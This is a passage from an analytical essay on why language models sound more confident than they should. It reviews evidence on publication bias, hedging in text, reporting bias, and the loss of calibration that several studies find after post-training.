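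*The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, the published version of the follow-up, concludes that researchers' tendency to leave insignificant results unwritten is much weaker than it was a decade earlier. The unwritten share fell from 65% to 28%, but the two teams sorted results differently. Moniz and colleagues asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached significance, which left no category for mixed results. If all the mixed results from 2002–2012 counted as null, the unwritten share for that period would be 32%. Some of those mixed results surely had a significant main hypothesis, so the real drop is probably between 4 and 37 percentage points.

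### How much of the literature is missing

Psychology has a publishing format, the *Registered Report*, that removes much of the incentive to stay silent. A journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. They found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

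Registered Reports come close to *forced-response data*, which are answers from everyone a researcher asks, including people who would otherwise have kept quiet. If psychologists' hypotheses in general held up 44% of the time, a supported hypothesis would have to be about 30 times as likely as an unsupported one to reach print in an ordinary paper. The true ratio is probably lower, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt, and ordinary papers may contain more false positives, which are written errors rather than missing results.

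The pattern also appears outside psychology. Lee cites Daniele Fanelli's count of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share with positive results passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005.

*It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used a language model to read 101,475 political science articles published since 2010. Of the 39,820 that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract and 1.7% reported only null results. Among studies whose authors had registered their plans in advance, 6.3% reported only null results.

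To judge how odd this is, Briggs and colleagues worked out how often political scientists should get a null result. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists, and an earlier estimate puts it at about 25% in this field. They assumed, generously, that three-quarters of the hypotheses are true, and they allowed the conventional 5% rate of false alarms when an effect doesn't exist:

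$$P(\text{null})=1-0.75\times 0.25-0.25\times 0.05=0.80.$$

If each study runs five independent tests, each with a 20% chance of a significant result, about a third of all studies should find nothing significant ($0.8^5\approx 0.33$). The abstracts fit this estimate only if about 4% of those null studies were published with a null result in the abstract. Across a range of plausible assumptions, significant results are ten to a hundred times as likely to be published as null ones.

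At TESS, strong results were only about three times as likely as null results to be published (62% versus 21%). Part of the difference presumably reflects the program's larger samples and its researchers' reluctance to waste data they had competed for. But Franco and colleagues counted whole studies, and a published study can still leave out null results. Researchers can try other analyses until one gives a significant result, or move a null result to an appendix. The estimate by Briggs and colleagues covers all the ways null results go missing. It depends on guesses about power and about how many hypotheses are true, but if it is even roughly right, many of the missing null results in political science came from researchers who did write a paper.

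### Why the authors kept quiet

The missing null results don't yet show that *confidence* decides who writes. Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed emails from researchers who had found null results and hadn't written a paper about them. Fifteen had given up because they believed such a paper had no chance of publication, even if they found the result interesting. Nine had turned to other projects, including one who called the findings "pretty inconclusive". The other two had eventually published papers that used smaller convenience samples and supported their original hypotheses.

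Most of these researchers were guessing what editors wanted, and some may have been sure of their null results. TESS is therefore strong evidence that the chance of someone writing depends on what they would have to say, which makes the missing text missing not at random (MNAR), but much weaker evidence that it depends on how sure they are. The emails also suggest that researchers will readily describe an inconclusive result when asked, though in private messages that presumably seldom end up in a training corpus.

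A null result is more likely to leave researchers in doubt when the study is small. Under Briggs and colleagues' assumptions, 70% of null results come from tests of effects that really exist, so a political scientist who gets one has good reason to feel unsure. Researchers can also conclude with confidence that any effect is too small to matter, but only 0.42% of the abstracts reported such a conclusion. Perhaps researchers don't write up even these confident negatives, or perhaps few studies are precise enough to support them.

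### Opinions, reviews and encyclopedias

Psychologists have studied confidence more directly, though mostly by asking people about their opinions. According to *Belief in the immutability of attitudes both increases and decreases advocacy* (2016), people who are more certain of an opinion are generally more willing to try to persuade others. In a Stanford dissertation, *Attitude certainty and attitudinal advocacy*, Cheatham (2017) distinguished being clear about what one thinks from believing that it is correct. In four studies, both kinds of certainty helped explain people's willingness to share an opinion, but only the belief that it was correct made them more eager to persuade others.

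Three further studies by Cheatham found that people advocated most when they felt very certain, least when they felt moderately certain, and slightly more than that when they felt unsure. Gal and Rucker (2010), in *When in Doubt, Shout!*, had already found that doubt can make people argue harder. In one of their experiments, which Christianity Today describes, students wrote down their views on animal testing, half of them with their weaker hand, which makes people less confident in what they write. All the students then wrote something persuasive with their stronger hand, and those who had started with the weaker hand wrote significantly more words.

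These experiments are evidence against the first step in the argument, that people write more when they feel confident. But they may support the second, that text expresses less doubt than people feel. A student who loses confidence and then writes a longer case against animal testing adds assertions to the written record but leaves out the doubt.

The experiments are limited evidence about who chooses to write. The students had to write something, so the word counts measure effort and are weak evidence of whether they would have posted anything unprompted. Other measures recorded only what people intended to do. Having an opinion also differs from knowing a fact, because someone unsure about animal testing can still argue for a position, while a forum reader with no idea why a boiler loses pressure has no answer to argue for.

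Star ratings in online reviews are often concentrated at the extremes, and a common explanation is that customers with middling opinions don't bother to write. However, confidence differs from strength of opinion, since a customer can be completely certain that a kettle is mediocre.

Wikipedia is closer to the boiler thread because its contributors are expected to know something. Julia Bear and Benjamin Collier analyzed 2008 survey responses from 1,598 occasional Wikipedia contributors in the United States. Women in this group edited fewer articles than men. Lower confidence in their own expertise statistically accounted for part of the difference, as did discomfort with changing other people's work. The news site ATTN: reprinted some of the survey statements, including "I don't think I have enough knowledge or expertise to contribute."

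This supports the first link for factual writing, but people may also gain confidence by editing. The sample also leaves out readers who never contribute, whom the hypothesis is mostly about.

A clean test on a question-and-answer site would ask a random sample of a question's readers what their answer is and how sure they are of it, then check which of them post. View counts are a poor substitute because many people who open a page about boiler pressure probably have the same problem and were never going to reply.

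### Are the people who write right?

As the example of a thousand readers showed, selection makes text more accurate if the people who write know more than those who don't, but not if they only feel more confident.

Statistical significance is a fairly good guide to which findings to believe when true hypotheses are common, but a bad one when they are rare. With the numbers that Briggs and colleagues use, a thousand tests would produce about 188 correct detections and 12 or 13 false alarms, so 94% of the significant results would concern real effects. The null results would miss a real effect 70% of the time. If only one hypothesis in ten were true, 64% of the significant results would be false alarms.

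Even when a significant result concerns a real effect, the published estimate tends to be too large, a problem statisticians call the *winner's curse*. If estimates follow a normal distribution and a study has 25% power, the true effect is about 1.29 standard errors, but an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Only estimates that exceed the true effect by chance can therefore be significant, and they average about 2.56 standard errors, twice the true effect. A literature made of such estimates would usually be right that an effect exists but would tend to overstate its size, even if every author reported honestly.

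Confident authors can also be wrong because they tested their claims badly. Lee cites a review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak baselines. The reviewers also concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does worse than the standard methods. Researchers in this field seem to be too confident about the successes they publish, while leaving their failures unreported.

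The evidence on everyday writing is less informative about accuracy. The Wikipedia survey measured people's confidence in their expertise but didn't test what they knew. If the women who held back knew as much as the men who contributed, Wikipedia lost some knowledge without its remaining articles becoming more accurate. The experiments by Gal and Rucker suggest that selection could even make text less accurate. If people argue hardest for beliefs that good evidence has just undermined, they write more when their beliefs are less likely to be true.

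### Writing without being sure

People also write because they don't know something. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, gathered a year of posts from 20 Reddit communities where people seek advice or support on subjects from personal finance to health anxiety. The median post was 162 words, so people who want help will write at some length about what they don't know.

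A corpus that includes question-and-answer threads may contain plenty of doubt, but much of it is in the questions, and a chatbot mostly writes replies. If it learns asking and answering as separate roles, the doubt in the questions may do little to make its answers more tentative. Replies also contain speculation and hedging, but only from people who had something to contribute.

Genre matters too, because exams and court hearings, for example, leave people little choice about whether to respond. Registered Reports show how much a rule change can achieve within one discipline, where the same kind of authors write for similar journals.

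Many people stay silent for reasons unrelated to confidence. At TESS, 38% of strong results also went unpublished. *Reporting all results efficiently* cites an estimate that 50 to 80% of projects funded by the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health lead to no publication. Some of those projects surely found nothing, but others may have ended because a student left or the money ran out. Such losses shrink a corpus but don't necessarily increase the share of confident writing in it.

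### What voters and software remove

Votes, editors and quality filters influence whether anyone reads a posted reply or trains a model on it. Goyal and colleagues studied this selection after posting in Reddit Answers, a search tool that retrieves Reddit discussions and combines comments from them into a single answer. They submitted 10,000 questions three times each and collected the threads it retrieved, which contained 14.68 million comments. This let them compare the comments the tool used with others from the same thread.

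The tool was much more likely to use comments that were already popular. The comments it used had a median score percentile of 0.91 within their thread, compared with 0.45 for the rest. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those it used.

The tool also favored formal and directive comments over personal ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in formality raised the odds of selection by 49%, and a similar increase in directive words such as "should" and "must" raised them by 7%. The same increase in the language of personal experience lowered the odds by 21%. Popularity and position in the thread explained about half of the association with formality and 37% of the association with personal experience. The rest could come from a bias in the tool, or from something the study didn't measure, such as how well a comment answered the question.

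A developer who filtered forum text by votes to train a model would presumably keep many of the same comments as Reddit Answers, which isn't itself a training corpus. Someone who saw only the filtered text might then attribute a gap to readers who stayed silent, when voters and software had created it. A developer who wants to fix the gap can recover downvoted comments by changing the filter, but not replies that nobody wrote.

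Selecting formal, directive comments doesn't guarantee a more confident result either. Reddit Answers used 17% more hedging words and 14% fewer words of certainty than the comments it quoted. It also used 98% fewer first-person singular pronouns, such as "I" and "my". A comment like "topping up the pressure worked for my boiler" might become "topping up the pressure may help", which sounds more cautious but omits the fact that the evidence comes from one person's experience.

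## Certainty in training corpora and its traces in models

Researchers have made several counts of the hedges in written replies and have looked for the same patterns in the text that models produce. Replies that people never wrote cannot be counted. The counts help test the second link in the argument, that text shows less doubt than people have, and the comparisons with models help test the third, that models learn this from the text.

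### Words of certainty by genre

Ulmer and colleagues compared 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific papers from the preprint site arXiv, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. They searched for many epistemic markers, excluding negated forms and words inside other words, such as "possible" in "impossible". The common markers and percentages varied by genre. The number 100 was very frequent in news articles, where it often came from people saying how certain they were, while 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

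Text therefore has no single level of certainty. A developer who adds more news to a corpus changes how much certainty it contains, even if nobody's reasons for writing have changed.

Ulmer and colleagues also examined 10,000 examples from each of four datasets for instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses demonstrations. Strengtheners outnumbered hedges in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. This somewhat supports the idea that demonstrations contain few admissions of doubt. But in every dataset except Aya, most of the markers were neutral or ambiguous, so the comparison uses only a minority of them. OpenHermes and UltraChat also consist largely of text that older chatbots generated. The certainty in that text may come from how developers trained those chatbots, so it is weak evidence about which people chose to write.

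Word searches can also count tentative statements as confident ones. On Stack Exchange, *Navigating the Grey Area* found the phrases "I'm sure" and "It must be" 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. Many of the people asking were being modest, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In the study's sample of 100 uses of "100%" in posts, 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three meant that the writer was completely certain.

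### Comparing the wording with the truth

Showing that authors overclaimed requires checking their claims. Even an accurate count of hedges isn't enough, because a true sentence without a hedge is not an overclaim. Adding "perhaps" to "Paris is the capital of France" would make the sentence worse. In the example of a thousand readers, the well-calibrated and the overconfident authors could all have written without hedges, which would make the hedge count zero in both threads even though 91% of the answers are right in one and 75% in the other.

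An informative count therefore compares the wording of claims with their accuracy. Medicine has some of the best data for this, because a later test can show whether a doctor's reading was right. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) used X-ray reports on patients who also had a CT scan, and treated the CT report as the truth because that scan is more detailed. It surveyed radiologists for the probabilities that each phrase conveys to them. Radiologists were generally underconfident with phrases like "possibly", since the findings were real more often than the wording implied, and overconfident with phrases like "likely", where they were real less often.

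A hedge count would have missed this completely, since "possibly" and "likely" are both hedges. Selective authorship is also an unlikely explanation, because a radiologist normally has to report on every X-ray that comes in. (There may be selection among the patients, though, if doctors ordered CT scans mainly when the X-ray was hard to read.)

*CheXthought* (2026), a collection of radiologists' step-by-step reasoning about chest X-rays, allows a similar comparison. The radiologists hedged in 44% of their accounts of good images and 84% of their accounts of poor ones, which are harder to read. Their hedging was a much weaker sign of whether they agreed with the original report on the image. In 23.0% of all accounts they were confident but disagreed with the report, and in 22.7% they hedged but agreed. Together with the overall rate of hedging, these figures imply that confident accounts agreed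 with the report 42% of the time and hedged accounts 37% of the time. The original report may be wrong, so agreement with it isn't quite a measure of accuracy. But a model that learned when to hedge from these accounts would learn more about image quality than about which readings to trust.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) made the same kind of count for language models. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so the hedges carried some information, but they were a poor warning because three-quarters of the wrong answers had none. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, a reader who used the wording to guess which was wrong would succeed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

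Most scientific claims can't be checked against a separate test, the way a diagnosis can be checked against a CT scan. *RIGOURATE* (2026) instead scores claims by how far they overstate the evidence in their own papers. The more overstated claims used more words like "will", "guaranteed" and "completely". This pattern is partly true by definition, since adding "completely" to a claim makes it harder for the evidence to support.

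Another approach is to compare statements of the same finding within a paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an open-weight OpenAI model to rate how strongly authors stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion of about 14,000 papers from eight journals. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference. The finding is equally likely to be true wherever it appears in the paper, so the authors can't have been well calibrated in both the abstract and the discussion.

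This matters for training because abstracts are usually free to read, while many full papers are behind paywalls. A corpus with only the abstracts would lack doubts that researchers expressed in the full papers. A developer can fix that by paying for the papers. Thelwall's result depends on one model's judgment and on journals from one publisher, but the design is good because it holds the claim fixed.

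Changes over time are harder to interpret. Thelwall cites a study of 2,652 articles from the journal *Science* that found a decline in hedging words between 1997 and 2021. The study links the decline to a more promotional style of writing. The decline could also mean that the evidence got stronger, or that tentative papers became less likely to be published there. Only the last of these explanations would be a form of selection.

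Checking claims against the truth can reveal overclaiming by the people who wrote, but not how many others had doubts and wrote nothing.

### The same words in models' answers

If models learn how to express certainty from text, the markers that are common in text should also be common in their answers. Ulmer and colleagues put exam-style questions to six commercial models and ranked the markers by how often each appeared. They compared this ranking with the rankings from their four corpora using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.33 to 0.53. Ignoring ties, this means that for two markers picked at random, the one more common in the corpus is also more common in the models' answers about 67% to 77% of the time. The correlations for percentages were weaker, from 0.06 to 0.47.

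This is weak evidence for the third link. Ulmer and colleagues didn't know whether any of the corpora were in the models' training data. More importantly, a ranking doesn't measure how much hedging there is overall. A model that hedged one-tenth as often as people do, but used "perhaps", "probably" and "might" in the same proportions, would match the human ranking perfectly. Almost any fluent writer of English would use "possible" more than "conceivably", so we should expect some correlation even if the models' overall level of confidence comes from somewhere else. The models had also been through post-training, where human raters tend to prefer answers without hedges.

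Comparing languages is more revealing, because one model can express certainty differently in each. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 59% of the epistemic markers in GPT-4o's Japanese answers were hedges. Strengtheners made up 80% of its markers in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. These differences broadly match linguists' findings about these languages. A preference for confident answers that applied equally to every language wouldn't produce this pattern. The simplest explanation is that the model learned each language's conventions from text in that language, although multilingual post-training could also have contributed. The small models in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* differed between languages in a similar way.

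The confidence models express also varies with the social setting. Ulmer and colleagues asked the six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in several roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. With a neutral prompt, most models expressed confidence in words or numbers, or not at all. When addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The questions were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the added doubt. People also hedge more when speaking to someone of higher status, and the models seem to have learned this pattern.

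*Navigating the Grey Area* tested how expressions of certainty and doubt in a prompt affect a model's accuracy. Each prompt contained a trivia question and the start of an answer, such as "I'm certain it's", which the model then completed. On four sets of questions, an early version of GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after hedged openings and 40% after confident ones. On one of the sets, the gap was 8 percentage points for GPT-3 and 3 for GPT-4, which got about 80% right either way. Expressions of certainty were more common in questions than in answers on Stack Exchange, so "I'm certain" may have led the model to continue as someone who needed help. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by retraining a model on different text.

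### Tracing a stated probability to training texts

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the training texts behind individual statements of confidence. They mainly used OLMo, a family of models whose developers have published the training data. Their method, called TracVC, has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and then gives a probability that its answer is right.
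2. A search engine retrieves ten training texts that resemble the question and answer ("content texts") and ten that resemble the request for a probability and the number the model gave ("confidence texts").
3. For each text, the researchers estimate how strongly it influenced the model's response.
4. They pair every content text with every confidence text and count which of the two had more influence.

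The third step uses *gradients*. The gradient for a text gives the direction in which training on that text would change the model's internal numbers. If the gradients for a training text and for the model's response point in similar directions, then training on the text would also have made the response more probable. With $g_d$ for the gradient of a training text $d$ and $g_r$ for the gradient of the response, including the question and the stated probability, the influence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

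$$\psi(d)=\frac{g_d\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_d\rVert\,\lVert g_r\rVert}.$$

The final result is the number of pairs in which the content text scored higher, divided by the number in which the confidence text did. A ratio above 1 means that texts about the subject had more influence. A ratio below 1 means that texts with words like "confidence" and "probability" did, whatever their subject. Xia and colleagues used 4,817 questions from five test sets:

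| Model | Pretraining texts | Post-training texts | Both | Pairs won by content texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

(The last column converts the combined ratio into a percentage, ignoring ties.)

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, although with only one 13-billion-parameter model, this is hard to distinguish from chance. The result also depends on how the scores are summarized, since OLMo2-13B's content texts scored lower in most pairs but higher on average.

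The search step matches words rather than meanings, so it can miss a relevant text that uses different vocabulary. It also keeps only ten texts of each kind from an enormous corpus, and some texts may belong in both groups. For every OLMo model, Xia and colleagues searched the same index of pretraining text, built from a corpus called Dolma v1.7, so the pretraining figures are reliable only to the extent that the index matches what each model was trained on. They used gradients because this takes less computation than removing a text and training the model again, but they acknowledge that such estimates can predict the effects of retraining poorly.

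I think a bigger problem is that leaving the stated probability out of the calculation hardly changed the combined ratios, which were then 0.75 for OLMo2-13B, 1.41 for OLMo2-7B and 1.17 for OLMo-7B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but a measure of what influenced a model's confidence should presumably depend on how confident the model was. The ratio may mostly reflect how much the retrieved texts resemble the question and the wording of the request.

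Even a perfect version of TracVC would not settle the selective authorship hypothesis. It ranks the influence of texts in the corpus, so it can't assign any influence to text that nobody wrote. A model that draws on relevant texts can also still overclaim if the people who wrote them had knowledge that the model lacks.

One result bears on the fourth link, that the habit survives post-training. Xia and colleagues repeated the analysis after successive stages of post-training, and the ratio for each model generally stayed on the same side of 1. They suggest pretraining may determine which kind of text has more influence, but the earliest versions they tested had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations.

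### What models learned from an earlier gap

Reporting bias, people's tendency to leave out the obvious, offers a precedent. Researchers know what is missing from the text in this case because they can compare it with the things it describes, such as bananas.

In 2021, Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colors. They compared the answers with counts of phrases like "green banana" in books and with the predictions of 14 small language models. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the models' predictions had a correlation of about 63 with the phrase counts but only 40 to 43 with people's judgments. For objects with one typical color, the models' predictions matched people's judgments slightly less well, on average, than the phrase counts did, so the models had learned the bias in the text and made it a little worse.

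A year later, Liu and colleagues gave the same test to much larger models. After seeing five examples, the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM named the typical color of more than 80% of the single-color objects, while the smallest GPT-3 named 20%. Choosing the color that appears most often with each object in books would have been right 44% of the time. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with people's judgments over all the objects rose from 53 to 66, while its correlation with the phrase counts fell from 62 to 60.

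The larger models must have used something other than how often each color word precedes "banana". Liu and colleagues suggest that longer passages may state the typical color, or that the models may have learned that unusual colors seldom follow words like "most". In either case, the corpus contained the information, and a big enough model could learn it. These models are now several generations old, and the result is best read as evidence that a skewed corpus doesn't always produce a skewed model.

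Learning how often things happen seems harder for language models than learning what is possible. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models gave a higher probability to the more plausible of two sentences. When the alternative was impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"), five models favored the plausible sentence 96% of the time on average. When it was merely unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"), they did so 78% of the time, compared with 95% for people. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but a gap remained at 30 billion parameters. Kauf and colleagues mention reporting bias as one difficulty, since how often people write about events doesn't match how often they happen, but they didn't isolate its effect.

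A newer study, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested models that connect images with text. Captions seldom mention where objects are relative to each other, what happened before or after, or what is absent from the picture. The study estimated that only 0.1% of captions in a public collection of about two billion images described a spatial relation. It then compared 32 versions of one type of model that differed in size and amount of training data. Greater scale improved counting, but it barely helped with negation and didn't help with spatial relations or time. Some commercial models from 2024 did much better, and one answered 98% of the spatial questions correctly, but their developers hadn't disclosed what they trained on.

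Unlike the hedge counts, the study also included an experiment, in which people captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from a standard caption dataset, two captions in a hundred contained a negation and two described a relation in time. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures were 52 and 44. Since the photographs were the same, the difference shows what people could have written but normally leave out. Asking for longer captions didn't have this effect, because people mostly added more of what they already tended to mention. If people leave out admissions of ignorance in the same way, a larger corpus of ordinary forum threads would not supply them, but asking a random sample of readers might.

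To test whether such captions would help, the study fine-tuned a model on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as the captions that mentioned numbers when the instructions asked for them. Counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of training on ordinary data. The gain is modest, but the comparison is fair and supports the claim that leaving something out of the training text can make a model worse at it.

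The analogy with doubt is limited because a caption's count of six cats is right for every model that learns from it, while a forum reader's "I don't know" describes only that reader. A model may be better or worse at answering questions about boilers than the reader is. Collecting such replies could teach a model how often people don't know something and how they say so, but it would need other evidence to learn which questions it can't answer reliably itself.

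## Confidence and abstention before and after post-training

If selective authorship alone caused overclaiming, base models would overclaim too, since they learn only from the text. Several developers publish both a base model and the assistant they made from it, so researchers can ask both the same questions. Most of these comparisons measure token-level confidence. On that measure, base models usually do well and assistants do badly.

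In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that language models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The following year, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was less well calibrated after *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose between pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration can get worse during this training even while accuracy improves.

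### Errors made with near-certainty

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. They asked 22,267 factual questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and PopQA, and told the models to reply with only a name. They defined a model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

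$$\bar p=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Bigr)^{1/T}.$$

A *near-certain* answer has a confidence of at least 95%. Each cell below gives the base model's figure first. The last column is calculated from the study's counts of right and wrong answers.

| Model | ECE | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
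| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

Near-certain errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Near-certain answers became less reliable, but by less than these multiples suggest, because the post-trained models were also near-certain about many more of their right answers. The last column accounts for this. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of its near-certain answers. All five base models meet that standard, and none of the post-trained models do.

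Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed 493, including a claim that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. When Huang and colleagues used some randomness to draw ten more answers to the same questions, about 68% of the errors came back unchanged.

That persistence matters because variation among a model's answers can indicate uncertainty. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, a measure of this variation identified the wrong one 78% of the time in the base models and 51% of the time, about chance, in the post-trained models.

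ECE rose by 0.24 to 0.36 after post-training, and most of that increase must come from higher confidence. Accuracy in the main results also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, which would make a model overconfident even if its confidence stayed the same. But a fall of that size could raise ECE by only about 0.08 to 0.11.

It isn't clear that accuracy fell. In the main results, Mistral-7B's accuracy drops from 52.3% to 41.6%, but in an appendix breakdown it rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. No weighting of the two datasets can reconcile these figures. The counts of near-certain errors also differ, with the appendix implying a rise from 63 to 1,630 for the same model. Near-certain errors increase greatly in every version of the numbers, so the increase seems real, but the exact multiples deserve little weight.

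A separate study that avoids this problem found a change in the same direction. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy rose after post-training in all six pairs, but calibration got worse. ECE ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 for the base models and from 0.11 to 0.42 for the post-trained models.

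### Taking away the chat format

An assistant normally receives a question in a chat format, where special markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's, while a base model receives plain text. The chat format might therefore cause some of the overconfidence, perhaps because it signals that the next speaker is a helpful expert.

Huang and colleagues tested this by giving three post-trained models the question as plain text, followed by "A:". The number of near-certain errors fell, but it stayed well above the base models' level:

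| Model | Base model | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the models' internal numbers account for most of the effect, but their counts don't clearly support this. Removing the format eliminated about half of the extra errors for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B.

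The plain-text prompts also differed in content as well as format. The prompt for base models included an instruction to give only the name and two worked examples, while the published prompt for the post-trained models had neither. Without them, a model may reply in a full sentence, which contains words like "the" and "official" that have many alternatives. These words lower the average probability, so a confident error can fall below the 95% threshold.

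Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a better-controlled version, giving the base and post-trained models the same plain-text prompt. On multiple-choice questions, post-training raised expected calibration error by an average of 0.131 without the chat format, and adding the format raised it by another 0.027. About five-sixths of the loss of calibration therefore remained without the format.

### Which stage of post-training does it

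Post-training usually has several stages, and a few developers publish a copy of the model after each one. Tülu 3, an open series built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, has three. The first is *supervised fine-tuning*, or training on demonstrations. The second is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. Huang and colleagues put their questions to each version:

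| Version | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| After demonstrations | 258 | 8% |
| After preference training | 621 | 12% |
| After verifiable rewards | 852 | 13% |

Answers were about three tokens long in every version, so differences in length can't explain the trend.

Selective authorship could have contributed to the errors added in the first stage, because the people who write demonstrations know the answer or look it up. But only a quarter of the additional errors appeared at that stage. The rest came from training on preferences and rewards, where a shortage of written doubt is at most an indirect cause.

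Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that every post-training stage also harmed calibration in OLMo 2, another open model, when it answered TriviaQA questions in its own words. They then had base models score the post-trained models' answers. On TriviaQA, using the base model's probabilities as the measure of confidence cut ECE from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.21 to 0.03 for OLMo 2.

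The base models' scores were much less reliable on three other sets of factual questions, where ECE stayed between 0.16 and 0.32. The models were scoring another model's answers, so this isn't quite a test of their own calibration, but it is a reason not to generalize from TriviaQA. Trivia enthusiasts wrote TriviaQA's questions, and the answers are presumably easy to find online. In theory, selective authorship should distort token-level confidence most on questions that few people answer in writing. Sorting questions by how much text answers them would test this. PopQA allows a rough version of that test because it records how many people view each subject's Wikipedia page.

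### Where the hedges go

Most users see a model's words but not its token probabilities. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked nine chat models from the GPT, Claude and Llama 2 families multiple-choice questions. When the prompt didn't mention certainty, the models used epistemic markers in at most 5% of their answers.

An answer can sound certain without words like "certainly". In a trivia game, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on answers that began with something like "I'm sure". A model can therefore overclaim just by not expressing uncertainty.

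To find where the preference for firm language starts, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same models, mostly using prompts that asked for an expression of certainty. Base models and those fine-tuned on demonstrations produced more hedges than strengtheners, while versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. If training text with too little doubt had taught the models to prefer firm language, the base models should have preferred it too.

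These results show which markers a model used when instructed to use one, but not how often it would express doubt without such an instruction. A corpus could have plenty of hedges relative to strengtheners and still lack most of the doubt that people felt, since plain statements outnumber both.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at what the training rewards. They gave an open-source reward model questions about capital cities, each with the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", that stopped before naming a city. The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for those that stressed certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. Because none of the openings named a city, wrong answers could not explain the low scores for hedging.

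The human choices behind such reward models show a slight tendency in the same direction. In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). People seem to have preferred plain statements to statements with either kind of marker.

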